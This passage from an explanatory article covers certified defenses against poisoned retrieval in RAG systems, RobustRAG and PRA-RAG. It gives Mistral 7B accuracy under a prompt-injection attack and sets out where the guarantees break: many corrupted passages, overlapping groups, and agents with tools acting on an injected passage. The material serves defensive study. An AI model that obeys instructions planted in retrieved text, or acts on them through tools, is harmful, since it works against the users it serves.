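The second method shows how averaging can be a safe way to combine outputs. Averaging raw scores let an attacker fool an image ensemble through one extremely confident member. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far any one member can move the average.

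The table gives results for the open model Mistral 7B on 100 questions per test, with ten passages, one of them malicious. The short-answer rows use keywords.

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| Short answers, recent news | 71% | 38% |
| Short answers, general questions | 61% | 26% |

On the news questions, an ordinary system was right 69% of the time without an attack and 5% of the time under a prompt injection, while RobustRAG with keywords stayed at 72%. That is far above the certified 38%, which is a lower limit that holds for every possible passage. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system, rather than ten times, because each run reads only one passage.

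The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and it disappears at five out of ten. In a web search, its strength depends on how many pages one person can push into the top results. Each run also has little information when it sees only one passage, which can lower ordinary accuracy. In one test, giving each run three passages instead of one removed a seven-point loss, but ten passages then make only four groups, so one bad passage can control a quarter of the votes.

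The groups must not overlap much either. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another defense with a provable aggregation rule, by default samples sets of three from eight retrieved texts. One corrupted text then appears in about 38% of the sets and two appear in about 64%, so a simple majority vote over such sets would lose its protection much sooner.

Separating the passages works because the defender knows where each one begins and ends. A jailbreak has no clean part to give to a majority of the members. In addition, RobustRAG's members only write answers, whereas an agent's run that reads a malicious passage and has permission to send email could act on the passage before any vote. The guarantee would hold for an agent only if the separate runs had no tools and the agent acted only on the combined answer.
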